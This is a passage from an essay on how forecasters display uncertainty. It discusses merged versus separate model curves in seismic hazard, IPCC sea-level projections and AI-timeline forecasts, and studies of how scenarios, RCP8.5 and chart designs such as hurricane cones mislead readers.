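A later version adds four assumptions about how regularly faults break, bringing the total to 5,760. One is that earthquakes occur at random, the assumption that did better than the regular schedule at Parkfield.

A made-up tree with two forks is enough to show how the branches become curves. Suppose that experts give a 60% weight to slow slip on a pair of faults and 40% to fast slip. They also give a 70% weight to the faults breaking separately and 30% to their breaking together. Breaking together produces fewer earthquakes but larger ones. The last two columns give the number of times that shaking at one site would exceed each level in 10,000 years:

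| Model | Weight | Strong shaking | Extreme shaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow slip, separate | 42% | 20 | 0.5 |
| Fast slip, separate | 28% | 40 | 1 |
| Slow slip, together | 18% | 12 | 3 |
| Fast slip, together | 12% | 24 | 6 |
| Weighted mean | | 24.6 | 1.75 |
| Median | | 20 | 1 |
| 90th percentile | | 40 | 6 |

The mean is the sum of the models' estimates, each multiplied by its weight. To find a percentile, analysts sort the models from lowest to highest estimate and add up their weights until the total reaches the chosen share. Repeating this at every level of shaking and joining the points gives a mean curve and a set of percentile curves.

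No single model produces the percentile curves. The 90th percentile for strong shaking comes from the model in which the faults slip fast and break separately, but for extreme shaking it comes from the model in which they break together. An engineer who treated the 90th percentile curve as a bad but possible case would be designing for faults that break both separately and together.

The mean for extreme shaking depends heavily on models with little weight. The last model has 12% of the weight but contributes 41% of the mean. In *Probability and Uncertainty in Seismic Hazard Analysis* (2005), Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer objected that a few extreme branches can control the mean for very rare levels of shaking. They also doubted that the weights were probabilities, since experts often choose them to rate how good each model is. They preferred a percentile to the mean. Robin McGuire,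 Allin Cornell and Gabriel Toro replied in *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* (2005).

The case for the mean is strong when the decision depends on expected losses. If the weights really are the chances that each model is right, the mean is the expected number of exceedances, and a builder who uses the median ignores part of the danger. But choosing a percentile doesn't avoid the problem with the weights, because percentiles depend on them too. If the experts in the example had rated both kinds of break equally likely, the mean for extreme shaking would rise by 40%, from 1.75 to 2.45, and the median would triple from 1 to 3.

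The California forecasts also show that a tree can give too little weight to an important possibility. The previous version, from 2008, largely ruled out earthquakes that jump from one fault to another, while UCERF3 allows them in all its branches. Mainly because of this change, the expected rate of earthquakes of around magnitude 6.7 fell by about 30%, and the chance of one of magnitude 8 or more within 30 years rose from about 4.7% to 7%. The spread of the 2008 branches gave little information about earthquakes that jump between faults, because hardly any of the weight was on them.

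### Sea level: a line outside the likely range

The IPCC treated the most uncertain ice-sheet processes differently in its 2021 report. One is the collapse of ice cliffs. Floating ice shelves hold back parts of the Antarctic ice sheet. If the shelves break up, they could expose cliffs too tall to support their own weight, and each collapse could expose a taller cliff behind it. Some models include this process and predict rapid ice loss, but some researchers doubt that it would happen on that scale.

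For very high emissions, the IPCC gave a likely range of 0.63 to 1.01 metres of sea-level rise by 2100, measured from the 1995 to 2014 average. This range leaves out the ice-cliff models. Projections that include them, together with the judgements of experts who expected larger ice losses, run from 0.63 to 1.60 metres. The IPCC had low confidence in these projections, so it drew their upper end as a separate dashed line and explained in the caption that the line isn't part of the likely range. The line reaches nearly 5 metres in 2150.

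For the likely range of sea-level rise, the IPCC took the lowest 17th percentile and the highest 83rd percentile from any accepted method of estimating ice loss, instead of averaging the methods. The resulting range is at least as wide as that of every method, and nobody has to choose weights. But it gives no single probability for a particular rise within the range, so an insurer can't calculate an expected loss from it.

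Robert Kopp and colleagues examined this choice in *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (2023). By ambiguity they mean uncertainty that experts can't express as one agreed probability distribution. They reviewed how earlier IPCC reports and regional assessments had presented sea-level rise and how local guidance had simplified the projections. In 2007 the IPCC gave a range of 0.18 to 0.59 metres that excluded rapid changes in ice flow. It stated the exclusion in words, which a planner could easily leave out when copying the numbers. The 2021 graph shows the ambiguous part as a line, which was meant to keep it visible when local planners adapt the figures.

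Merging would have added little here. Suppose that the projections with the uncertain processes give a 17% chance of more than 1.6 metres, and that the chance without them is close to zero. If the first group has a weight of 10%, the merged chance is 1.7%. With a weight of 50%, it is 8.5%. The result depends almost entirely on the weight, and no one had good grounds for choosing it, so publishing either figure would have been false precision.

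The separate line has drawbacks too. A port manager in a hurry may ignore it because it is labeled "low confidence", but the label means that scientists have little trust in their estimate, not that the outcome is improbable. Or the manager may take the line for the worst possible case, when it is only an 83rd percentile and the projections behind it leave up to a 17% chance of something higher.

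Keeping the dashed line separate does make it easy to revise. In *The West Antarctic Ice Sheet may not be vulnerable to marine ice cliff instability during the 21st century* (2024), Mathieu Morlighem and colleagues simulated the sudden loss of the ice shelf in front of Thwaites Glacier. Their models didn't produce a runaway collapse of cliffs this century. A planner who accepts this result can lower the dashed line and leave the likely range unchanged. If the IPCC had published only a merged curve, the planner couldn't have removed one model's contribution from it.

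### Biological anchors: six curves and a weighted average

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used both displays in a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, which would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train such a system, and when somebody could afford it. Since nobody knew the first quantity, she estimated it from several comparisons with biology, the "anchors":

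| Anchor | What it compares training with | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a brain performs while a person grows up | 5% |
| Short horizon | Training a brain-sized network on tasks with quick feedback | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same, with slower feedback | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, with very slow feedback | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
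| Evolution | The computation all animal brains have performed since they first evolved | 10% |
| None of these | | 10% |

The lowest anchor is based on the assumption that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and so about 10²⁴ in the billion seconds, or 32 years, it takes to reach full adulthood. For the highest anchor, evolution, Cotra multiplied roughly 10²⁵ operations a second, for all animals together, by 10¹⁶ seconds to get 10⁴¹. The second figure is about 56 doublings above the first, whereas the thresholds in the doubling example differed by eight at most.

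Cotra then estimated how quickly computing would get cheaper, algorithms would improve and spending would grow. This gave each anchor its own cumulative curve, and she plotted these alongside their weighted average. The average reached 10% in 2031, 50% in 2052 and nearly 80% in 2100.

The weights largely determine which anchor sets the median. The lifetime and short-horizon anchors, which require the least computation, have 25% of the weight between them, and the next two, the medium-horizon and genome anchors, have 40%. The average therefore crosses 50% roughly when the medium-horizon and genome curves are rising. People who quoted the median of 2052 were mostly relying on Cotra's view of those two anchors. Anyone who thought quick feedback would be enough could see from the separate curves that their own date should be much earlier.

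Cotra herself moved in that direction. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), her median was 2040, 12 years earlier than it had been two years before. She now found training with quick feedback more plausible, set a somewhat lower bar for transformative AI, and took more account of AI speeding up its own development. Some of her other reasons were new evidence, such as the continued success of larger models, but none was a new finding about brains or evolution.

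Later systems tested the lifetime anchor, which was the lowest. According to Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, the language model it released in 2023. That is about 20 times the brain's total, yet GPT-4 did not transform the world. This ruled out the simplest version of the anchor but didn't refute the anchor itself, because Cotra had allowed for machines learning less efficiently than brains. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave probabilities between 35% and 65% for AI that beats top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Cotra's average had given only a 10% probability of transformative AI by 2031. The milestones differ, and the later forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development, but the definitions are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

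Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that the computation a brain or evolution uses is little guide to what a differently designed machine would need. If he is right, all six anchors could be wrong together. Cotra had reserved 10% for the possibility that none of them was right, but that doesn't indicate whether AI would come earlier or later. Keeping the curves separate didn't solve this either, because they gave widely different estimates of the computation needed but all assumed that computation was the right thing to count.

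### What averaging assumes

The case for averaging comes from a rule of probability. If exactly one of several models is right, and model i has probability wᵢ of being that one, then

P = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + wₙPₙ

where Pᵢ is the chance of the event according to model i. No other way of combining the models gives the right answer under that condition. This is why the merged curve in the doubling example keeps the early risk that the central curve leaves out.

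The condition is often false. The models may all share a mistake, as the anchors may have, or the forecasts may come from people who each know part of the truth. Some analysts therefore average the logarithms of the odds instead. In the doubling example, this lowers the merged chance of arrival by year 5 from 20% to 6%. The minister would then wait instead of buying protection, although the experts and their weights are the same.

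One alarmist can keep the result high under ordinary averaging, while one expert who is almost certain that nothing will happen can pull it close to zero under the other rule. This choice has affected reactor studies. Brothers (2005), in *Review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of the Draft NUREG Report*, described several ways of combining experts' estimates of how often a reactor's cooling pipes break, and recommended a sensitivity analysis. The final version of the NUREG report, in 2008, acknowledged that other ways of combining the estimates could give significantly different frequencies.

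When averaging models, weather forecasters can weight each one by its track record. Jackson and colleagues cite this practice as a precedent for averaging several models of AI risk, but no such record exists for catastrophes. A model's success in forecasting small events is only a rough guide to how well it forecasts large ones.

Jackson and colleagues see another use for rival models, which doesn't need weights. If models with different assumptions give similar results, people can have more confidence in them. If the results diverge, analysts know which assumptions to investigate. Models can also disagree about the size of a risk and still rank the remedies in the same order. Suppose that one policy in the doubling example would double the doubling time, and another would raise the threshold from 10 doublings to 12. The chance of arrival by year 5 would change as follows:

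| | No policy | Slower doubling | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| D = 0.5 | 50% | 8% | 36% |
| D = 1 | 8% | 0.3% | 4% |
| D = 2 | 0.3% | less than 0.01% | 0.1% |

Slower doubling does more good than the other policy on all three curves. If the two cost the same, a minister can choose slower doubling without deciding which expert to believe. Merging the curves first would lead to the same choice, but the minister would not learn that every expert's curve supports it.

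### Choosing a display for a decision

A merged curve suits someone who has to act once, can't wait to learn more, and cares about expected losses. A builder deciding how strong to make a hospital needs a single design, even if there are four theories of the fault. An insurer with thousands of policies needs one price for each. If modelers don't merge the models for these people, somebody less qualified will reduce them to one curve, probably by picking one of them.

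They still need to know how much the weights matter. In the doubling example, the minister should buy protection if the half-year doubling time has more than 20% of the weight and wait if it has less than 4%, however the other two curves share the rest. The split between those two affects the decision only when the half-year weight is between these limits. Equal weights give the half-year curve 33%, and a dispute over whether it deserves 25% or 40% doesn't need settling, because both are above 20%. A forecaster who publishes a mixture should print the weights and these limits beside it.

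Separate curves are better when the experts disagree about how the danger works and the decision can be made in stages. In 2012, Britain's Environment Agency published a plan for protecting London and the Thames estuary from flooding, based on a rise in water levels of about 0.9 metres by 2100. The agency also tested its options against an extreme rise of 2.7 metres, to which it gave no probability. It chose a sequence of measures that later managers could speed up or replace if the water rose faster, and it specified which measurements would trigger those changes. A merged curve would have added little, because the managers didn't have to decide in 2012 which model was right.

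Separate curves are also more honest when nearly all of the merged result comes from a weight that nobody can justify, as with the ice cliffs. Their main weakness is that officials can cite whichever curve suits them, such as the latest if they want to delay or the earliest if they want to act. A forecaster can make this harder to do by stating how likely the other curves would have to be for the official's choice to be wrong. In the minister's case, waiting is a mistake if the half-year curve has more than a one-in-five chance of being right, so an official who waits should have to explain why the chance is lower than that.

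Many forecasters could draw both the individual models, as thin lines, and their average, as a thick one. Ord's essay for Forethought reproduces a graph of leading AI forecasts from 2023 as cumulative curves on the same axes. Each curve takes at least 50 years to climb from 10% to 90%, so the forecasters disagree less than their medians suggest. Separate curves can therefore show agreement as well as disagreement, if each one shows its own uncertainty.

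## Whether readers take a scenario for a prediction

An official who sees several curves or scenarios can still pick one and forget its conditions. Several newspapers did this with the year in *AI 2027*. Careless reading explains some of these mistakes, but experiments show that a detailed story can also change the probabilities people give, including professional forecasters, even when they are trying to judge carefully.

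### Why a detailed story seems more likely

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would completely suspend relations that year. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

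Those answers can't both be right, because every future with an invasion and a suspension is also a future with a suspension:

P(suspension) = P(invasion and suspension) + P(suspension without invasion)

Suppose an invasion has a 2% chance and would lead to a suspension one time in five. The chance of both is then 0.4%. If there is also a 0.1% chance of a suspension for some other reason, the total chance of a suspension is 0.5%. An added detail can rule out some of the futures in which the event happens but can't add any, so it can't raise the probability. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, points out that the forecasters can't have read the shorter question as "suspension but no invasion", because each group saw only one version.

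Students made the same mistake. They gave a 2.2% chance to a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, but 3.1% to a Californian earthquake that caused such a flood. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together. An invasion of Poland could well have led to a suspension of diplomatic relations, and people who think of that link raise their estimate of the chance that both would happen.

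Answers to a question about heart attacks support this explanation. Of 115 students, 58% thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the question gave the heart attack to one man and the age to another, unrelated man, only 29% made the equivalent mistake. Both versions added a detail, but only the first offered a reason for the heart attack.

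The story may also have given the forecasters useful information. Poland was under martial law in July 1982, and someone asked only about diplomatic relations might not have thought of Poland. If so, 0.14% was too low, and the scenario corrected an oversight. The experiment can't show which estimate was closer to the truth. Neither event happened in 1983, but that is consistent with both groups' very low estimates.

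Scenarios can also make people underestimate a danger. Tversky and Kahneman warned that scenarios bias people towards outcomes that need a chain of likely steps and away from outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways. If a plan has seven steps, each 90% likely to succeed, the story in which everything works is easy to tell but has only a 48% chance of happening. Failure is slightly more likely, yet no single way of failing has more than a 10% chance. Many catastrophes can also happen in a lot of unlikely ways, which is why the reactor engineers had to add up so many sequences.

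### Odds that add up to more than 100%

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes exercises in which experts worked through detailed scenarios, such as Quebec leaving Canada. Doing so raised the probabilities they gave so much that their estimates for mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100%.

The open-minded experts, who were otherwise the better forecasters, were the most prone to this. CXO Advisory's summary of the book lists it as the danger of open-mindedness. These experts were also better at learning from surprises. According to Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, they revised their beliefs by about 59% of the amount that probability theory prescribes, compared with 19% for experts who relied on one big idea. People who readily take new possibilities seriously may also find it hard to lower the probabilities they gave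 to the old ones.

Such inflation could easily change a decision. The minister in the doubling example should buy protection if the chance of the danger arriving early is above 10%. Suppose the minister's first estimate is 6%. An adviser then describes three ways the danger could arrive early, and the minister gives each of them 4%. The total is now 12%, so the minister buys. That may be right if the adviser described a route the minister had overlooked. But if the original 6% already covered all three, the minister has doubled the estimate without learning anything new.

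Checking that the probabilities of all the options add up to 100% is an easy precaution. A later forecasting project taught this rule to some of its participants when training them to develop scenarios. The project's training took less than an hour a year, and Collins, in *Better forecasting*, counts it as a rare case of training against bias that worked.

Asking for counts instead of percentages may help too. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, describes the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's claim that many such biases disappear when questions use frequencies. Tversky and Kahneman had found a similar effect. When they asked students what percentage of men had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had them, 65% gave the higher figure to the narrower group. When they asked how many men out of 100 were in each group, only 25% did. A forecaster could ask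 in how many of 100 possible futures a danger arrives by 2030, although nobody can survey those futures.

### The futures that nobody wrote down

In *Improving the way we think about projecting future energy use and emissions of carbon dioxide* (2008), Granger Morgan and David Keith used such findings to criticise energy and climate scenarios. Planners write scenarios to broaden people's expectations, but Morgan and Keith argued that a few detailed storylines are more likely to narrow them, because each detail makes a storyline seem more probable and other routes to the same outcome harder to think of. They wanted analysts to tailor projections to the needs of particular decision-makers instead.

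In the lake example's boom scenario, the algae grow quickly because farming expands and farmers defeat limits on fertiliser. A leaking sewer or a run of hot summers could have the same effect. Councillors who have read a vivid account of the farmers' campaign may relax once the farmers accept the limits. They would be safer if they kept measuring the algae, because that would reveal fast growth whatever its cause.

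An experiment shows how easily people overlook what is missing from a list. In *Fault Trees*, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) asked people how often various faults stop a car from starting. People given a full list of causes attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems". For another group, the researchers removed several major causes from the list, which should have raised that share to about 47% but raised it only to 14%.

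Innovations Report's *Overconfidence leads to bias in climate change estimations* describes a study by Keller and colleagues, who found that past emissions scenarios could miss as much as 40% of a probabilistic projection. Anyone who treated the highest and lowest of those scenarios as limits would have been unprepared for outcomes with a combined probability of up to 40% under that projection. The projection also rests on assumptions, so 40% is not a measured error rate.

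Morgan and Keith make a good case against relying on a few detailed scenarios, but they don't show that people would think of more possibilities if they had no scenarios at all. A manager who receives only one forecast has even less reason to look for other ways events could unfold.

### Whether scenarios make people less sure of themselves

Defenders of scenario planning can accept that stories inflate probabilities and reply that this can help correct another bias. People are usually overconfident, so the ranges they give are too narrow. In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Paul Schoemaker suggested that a vivid story about an extreme outcome could counteract this overconfidence by making the outcome seem believable.

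He tested the effect on business students, who gave ranges for quantities such as a profit margin or market share. Their ranges widened after they used scenarios. But the experiments had no control group, so thinking about the question for longer might have had the same effect. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) used a control group and got the opposite result. Their psychology students forecast quantities such as world population and Chicago's murder rate five decades ahead, and those who had read scenarios became more confident.

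In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) thought the students' familiarity with the subject might explain the difference. They ran tests with experts who were advising American transport agencies on real investments, such as roads, railways and ports, for the next 30 years. Before a workshop, each expert recommended for or against each investment and rated their confidence. At the workshop, the experts spent the morning on one scenario and compared results from all the scenarios after lunch.

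Experts revised most of their judgements, but their confidence hardly changed. In the first workshop, they revised 55% of their 343 judgements. They were "highly certain" of 158 before the exercise and 157 afterwards. In the second, they revised 69% of 285 judgements, while their average confidence went from 0.811 to 0.814. These workshops had no control group either, because the agencies needed everyone's advice.

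After the morning session, experts were more favourable to investments that did well in their assigned scenario and less favourable to those that did badly. The researchers had assigned scenarios at random within each professional group, so an expert's assignment was no evidence that the scenario was more likely. Some change was still reasonable, since an expert might have discovered a use for a railway that nobody had considered. But an agency that showed its advisers only one scenario would probably get advice that favoured investments suited to that scenario. By the end of the exercise, the experts also preferred more flexible ways of making the investments, as scenario planners hope.

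There is still little evidence. *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) cites a count of 23 ways to create scenarios, few of which anyone has tested. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, 2025) reports that a method designed to make people expect surprises succeeded in a controlled experiment. Getting people to expect surprises may be a better aim than only widening their ranges, but the experiment was a simulated exercise, which can't show whether real planners would be better prepared for a surprise.

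### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

The best-known case of readers taking a scenario for a prediction is RCP8.5. Climate modellers needed new emissions pathways before economists had finished the social and economic scenarios to go with them, so researchers chose four pathways from existing work and named each after the extra energy the atmosphere would trap in 2100. RCP8.5 was the highest, at 8.5 watts per square metre. It represented roughly the 90th percentile of the published scenarios without climate policy, and its strong warming made the effects easy to distinguish from natural variation.

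RCP8.5 assumed a population of about 12 billion in 2100, slow technological progress and heavy coal use. The researchers who chose the four Representative Concentration Pathways, including RCP8.5, warned that the pathways were not forecasts and that the differences between them did not measure the effects of climate policy, because they came from different models with different assumptions about society.

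RCP8.5 was nevertheless the only one of the four pathways whose original scenario contained no climate policy, so it looked like the natural baseline for the other three. Keywan Riahi and colleagues (2011), who designed it, encouraged this reading in *RCP 8.5* by describing it as a fairly conservative business-as-usual case. Many later studies called it business as usual without the qualification, and compared the damage under it with that under a lower pathway to show what the world would gain from cutting emissions.

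Something similar had happened with the IPCC's scenarios from 2000. They had no official business-as-usual case, but people who have to compare a policy with something will find a baseline anyway. Schenk and Lensink (2007), in *Communicating uncertainty in the IPCC's greenhouse gas emissions scenarios*, noted that some of the scenarios' developers described B2 as "dynamics as usual", while readers without guidance were free to choose even A1FI, the scenario with the most fossil fuel use.

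"Business as usual" is also ambiguous. It can mean a world in which governments never adopt climate policies, or one in which they keep the policies they have. The two meanings were similar when few countries had such policies, but by 2020 many did, and solar and wind power had become much cheaper.

### The dispute over RCP8.5

In *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters (2020) objected to using that label for RCP8.5, a high-emissions pathway. RCP8.5 would warm the world by nearly 5°C by 2100, whereas they expected about 3°C from the policies of the time. Reaching such high emissions would generally require coal use to increase fivefold by the end of the century, which is possibly more coal than anyone can recover. They accepted the pathway as a way to study extreme risks, but wanted researchers to stop presenting it as the likely result of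 taking no further action. They feared that exaggerating the danger could make people think cutting emissions was hopeless.

Pielke and Ritchie (2021), in *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality*, treated the misuse of climate scenarios as a failure of research integrity. They argued that a policy is a prediction, because anyone who commits to it expects it to turn out better than the alternatives. It therefore helps little to tell a government that a scenario isn't a forecast when it has already used the scenario as the baseline in a cost-benefit analysis.

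Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy (2020) defended the pathway in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They found that total emissions since 2005 had been within 1% of RCP8.5, and that RCP8.5 was also the best match for the emissions expected up to mid-century under current and stated policies. The agreement up to 2020 is weak evidence, because the four pathways had hardly separated by then. The claim about mid-century matters more, but it depends on how much carbon dioxide people release by clearing land, which is harder to measure than emissions from fuel.

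The physics offers a better defence of using RCP8.5. In its 2021 report, the IPCC said that such high emissions had a low likelihood, but it kept using the simulations. Warming could make soils and forests release more carbon or absorb less, so carbon dioxide concentrations could reach high levels even if people emitted less than in RCP8.5. A coastal engineer can therefore learn from the simulations without expecting coal use to grow as much as the scenario assumes. An economist who uses them to estimate the benefit of a carbon tax has to expect that growth, or at least say that the baseline is improbable.

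Opinions about what is plausible also change. In 2008, when China's coal use was growing rapidly, some economists argued that without a serious policy response even the most pessimistic scenarios might underestimate emissions. In 2020 the usual complaint was that the highest scenario was far too high. Both judgements were reasonable given the trends at the time, so anyone who estimates the likelihood of an emissions scenario should date the estimate.

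### The scenarios for the next round of climate models

Modelling groups around the world run the same experiments under the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, now in its seventh round. Part of it, ScenarioMIP, chooses the emissions scenarios, which will also feed into the IPCC's next assessment. AEI's *Constructing Climate Catastrophism*, a critical article from the American Enterprise Institute that appeared before the new set's release, listed six scenarios. They were High, Medium, Medium-Low, Low and two routes to the goals of the Paris climate agreement. According to AEI, three of them derive from older scenarios, for which the IPCC's 2021 report gives these levels of warming by 2081–2100:

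| New scenario | Older scenario | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5 | 4.4°C | 3.3–5.7°C |
| High | SSP3-7.0 | 3.6°C | 2.8–4.6°C |
| Medium | SSP2-4.5 | 2.7°C | 2.1–3.5°C |
| Low | SSP1-2.6 | 1.8°C | 1.3–2.4°C |

In the project's design paper, van Vuuren and colleagues call the emissions in the old top scenario implausible, citing cheaper renewable energy, climate policies and recent emissions. Critics of that scenario have largely won the argument about its emissions. But the 90% range for SSP3-7.0 reaches 4.6°C, so dropping the highest emissions doesn't rule out 4.4°C of warming. A newspaper that reported the change as ruling out extreme warming would be confusing a scenario's emissions with the warming that could result from them.

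The designers give no probabilities for the scenarios they kept, so a researcher who needs a baseline could repeat the old mistake by choosing High. Hausfather and Peters already considered SSP3-7.0 unlikely in 2020. Medium, which roughly continues current policies, is closer to what most people mean by business as usual.

AEI's *Climate Science Is About to Make a Huge Mistake* (2024) criticizes a related proposal by Meinshausen and colleagues to keep new emissions pathways separate from the social and economic scenarios behind them. It objects that questions of plausibility would again become "someone else's job". Separating them lets climate modellers start work sooner, and it suits coastal engineers, who need to know only what a given greenhouse gas concentration would do. But the objection is sound if nobody assesses plausibility before other researchers start using the pathways. With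 RCP8.5, the most prominent correction came nine years after the paper that described the pathway.

### How many scenarios, what to call them and whether to give odds

None of these experiments compared three scenarios with four or six, so advice about the number rests mostly on experience. An even number does little to stop readers from taking one scenario as the forecast. The IPCC's four storylines in 2000 had no middle one, and neither did the four later pathways, but readers still treated one as the baseline. Including two different routes to the worst outcome is more useful, as Morgan and Keith's criticism implies. The lake council could read one scenario in which farms feed the algae and another in which a sewer does, so that neither seems to be the only way the water could become unsafe.

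A scenario's name should state its most important assumption. "RCP8.5" meant nothing to most readers, so people called it "business as usual" instead. "Coal use grows fivefold" would have been harder to mistake for a baseline. Names and details can also suggest approval. Schenk and Lensink complained that the IPCC's B1 scenario, widely seen as the good one, included a strong welfare system that its emissions did not require. In the lake example, "algae double every year" is a more neutral name than "managed growth", which sounds like what sensible people should expect.

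With three columns, many readers will probably take the middle one as the forecast. A forecaster who agrees should say so and give the middle scenario's probability. One who doesn't should explain why that scenario is in the middle, for instance because its doubling time lies between those of the other two. Saying nothing can lead readers to a worse decision. The minister in the doubling example would wait after seeing only the middle curve but buy protection after seeing the merged one.

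Forecasters should assign probabilities to ranges of outcomes rather than to storylines, because the exact future in any storyline has almost no chance of happening. "A 20% chance of the boom" is meaningful only if the forecaster says which futures count as a boom, such as all those in which the algae double in less than nine months. Derbyshire and colleagues object that probabilities are legitimate only when someone can list all the possibilities. Adding a category for everything else completes the list, but the car experiment suggests that people will give that category too low a probability.

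*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one team write detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes and an independent team of insurance underwriters estimate their probabilities and losses. It follows the example of a US government exercise in which insurers estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium in Atlanta. The instructions give the street corner, the wind speed and the amount of explosive. The 2024 exercise set the explosion on 19 September 2023, and because that date had passed, planners could use as much detail as they liked and nobody could take the scenario for a prediction.

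Independent underwriters would have less reason than the authors to believe a story, but they would still have to read it, and its details could sway them as they swayed the forecasters in Istanbul. They could guard against this by estimating the probability of the outcome before reading the story, then revising the estimate only if the story describes a route to that outcome they had missed.

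## What readers learn from ranges and overlaid curves

Stories can make an outcome seem more likely, so forecasters who worry about this effect may prefer to publish curves or a shaded range. Researchers have tested such displays on members of parliament, online volunteers and people asked to imagine protecting alpacas from frost. Many of these readers could read a number off a chart but misunderstood what the lines or shading represented.

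### An IPCC graph and its two kinds of uncertainty

The IPCC's 2007 summary for policymakers contains a graph of global warming up to 2100. Three coloured lines show the average result of many climate models for the emissions scenarios A2, A1B and B1. Shading around each line shows how far the models differ, and grey bars at the side give the likely range for each of the six illustrative scenarios. A fourth line shows what warming would be if greenhouse gas concentrations had stayed at their level in 2000.

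The gaps between the coloured lines come from differences in how people might live and produce energy, while the shading comes from scientists' imperfect knowledge of the climate. In *The unseen uncertainties in climate change*, McMahon, Stauffacher and Knutti (2015) interviewed 43 people for about 50 minutes each to find out whether readers could tell these apart. The interviewees were politicians, officials, journalists, graphic designers, academics and three climate scientists. The climate scientists could separate the two kinds of uncertainty, but none of the other 40 clearly could, even though many had doctorates.

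Readers commonly thought that each coloured line was a different climate model, not a different emissions scenario. The IPCC's best estimates for the end of the century were 1.8°C of warming under scenario B1 and 3.4°C under A2. The 1.6°C gap comes from the difference in emissions, but a reader who thinks the lines are two models will conclude that scientists disagree by that much about a single future. Some interviewees decided the errors were so large that the data meant nothing. Many also thought the lowest line represented the best available outcome, although it shows a hypothetical world in which greenhouse gas concentrations stay constant.

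The same 40 non-specialists were fairly good at reading values off the axes, averaging 0.76 on a normalised scale, but they averaged only 0.29 for understanding the graph. McMahon and colleagues tested just one version of the graph, without the report's text, on people who had answered an email invitation. Their interviews show that these readers struggled to understand this graph, but not which change would have helped.

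The overlaid curves for the doubling example could cause the opposite mistake, in which the minister takes uncertainty for a choice between policies. The curves look much like the IPCC's lines, but the gaps between them exist because the doubling time is unknown. Narrowing those gaps takes better measurements rather than a policy decision. The minister can't tell from the shape of the curves which kind of gap a graph shows.

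### Hurricane cones and hurricane tracks

The US National Hurricane Center publishes a cone that starts at a storm's present position and widens along its expected path. The Center sizes the cone from its recent forecast errors, so that the middle of the storm should leave it about one time in three. The cone doesn't show how large the storm is, and dangerous winds can reach well beyond it.

*Misinterpretations of the "Cone of Uncertainty" in Florida during the 2004 Hurricane Season* (Kenneth Broad and colleagues, 2007) describes two common mistakes. Some people looked only at the line down the middle of the cone, and others treated its edge as the edge of the danger. In August 2004 the line for Hurricane Charley pointed towards Tampa, but the storm turned and came ashore near Punta Gorda, well to the south. Punta Gorda was inside the cone, yet the landfall surprised many people who had been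 watching the line.

Forecasters can draw a set of possible hurricane tracks instead of a cone. Ian Ruginski and colleagues (2016) compared three versions of the cone with a single track and with a set of tracks. According to seminar slides by Lace Padilla, who worked on the experiment, participants rated the damage a hurricane would do to a platform from 1 to 7. Their ratings depended on the display. People who saw a cone tended to think the storm would grow, apparently because the cone widens.

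Tracks remove most of that problem but create another. In a follow-up University of Utah study, covered in ENN's *Interpreting Hurricane Forecast Displays Can Be Difficult for General Public*, people misread both displays. When shown a set of tracks, they expected more damage at a place directly under a line than at a place between two lines. The lines were only a sample of the possible paths, and a different sample could have had a line over the second place instead.

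Readers could easily make both mistakes with dates too, though nobody has tested whether they do. The Ditlevsens' interval for the collapse of the Atlantic circulation ended in 2095, and a planner could treat that year as a limit, as some Floridians treated the edge of the cone. On a graph of several AI forecasts, a year that is one forecaster's median may look more dangerous than the years around it.

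### How many forecasts to put on one chart

During the Covid-19 pandemic, more than 50 research groups sent forecasts of American deaths to a shared website. Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues used these forecasts in *Multiple Forecast Visualizations (MFVs)* (2022) to test how many a chart should show. In November 2021 they asked 200 people to rate their trust in each of 16 charts from 0 to 100. Fifteen of the charts showed between one and 15 forecasts, and the other showed a 95% confidence interval.

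Trust rose as the number of forecasts went from two to nine, then levelled off. But people trusted the interval most, about 10 points more than a single median line and 18 to 36 points more than charts with two or more forecasts. In a second experiment, with 299 people and forecasts that were closer together, trust didn't clearly level off at any number. It levelled off at seven when the researchers added an unusually optimistic forecast to the charts, and at five when they added an unusually pessimistic one.

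Participants also predicted whether deaths would rise or fall over the next two weeks. Deaths fell by 32%. The interval and the single line, which people trusted most, were among the worst displays for predicting this. This result is limited because both experiments used the same two weeks, so any display that made people expect a fall would have scored well. If deaths had risen, the ranking might have been quite different.

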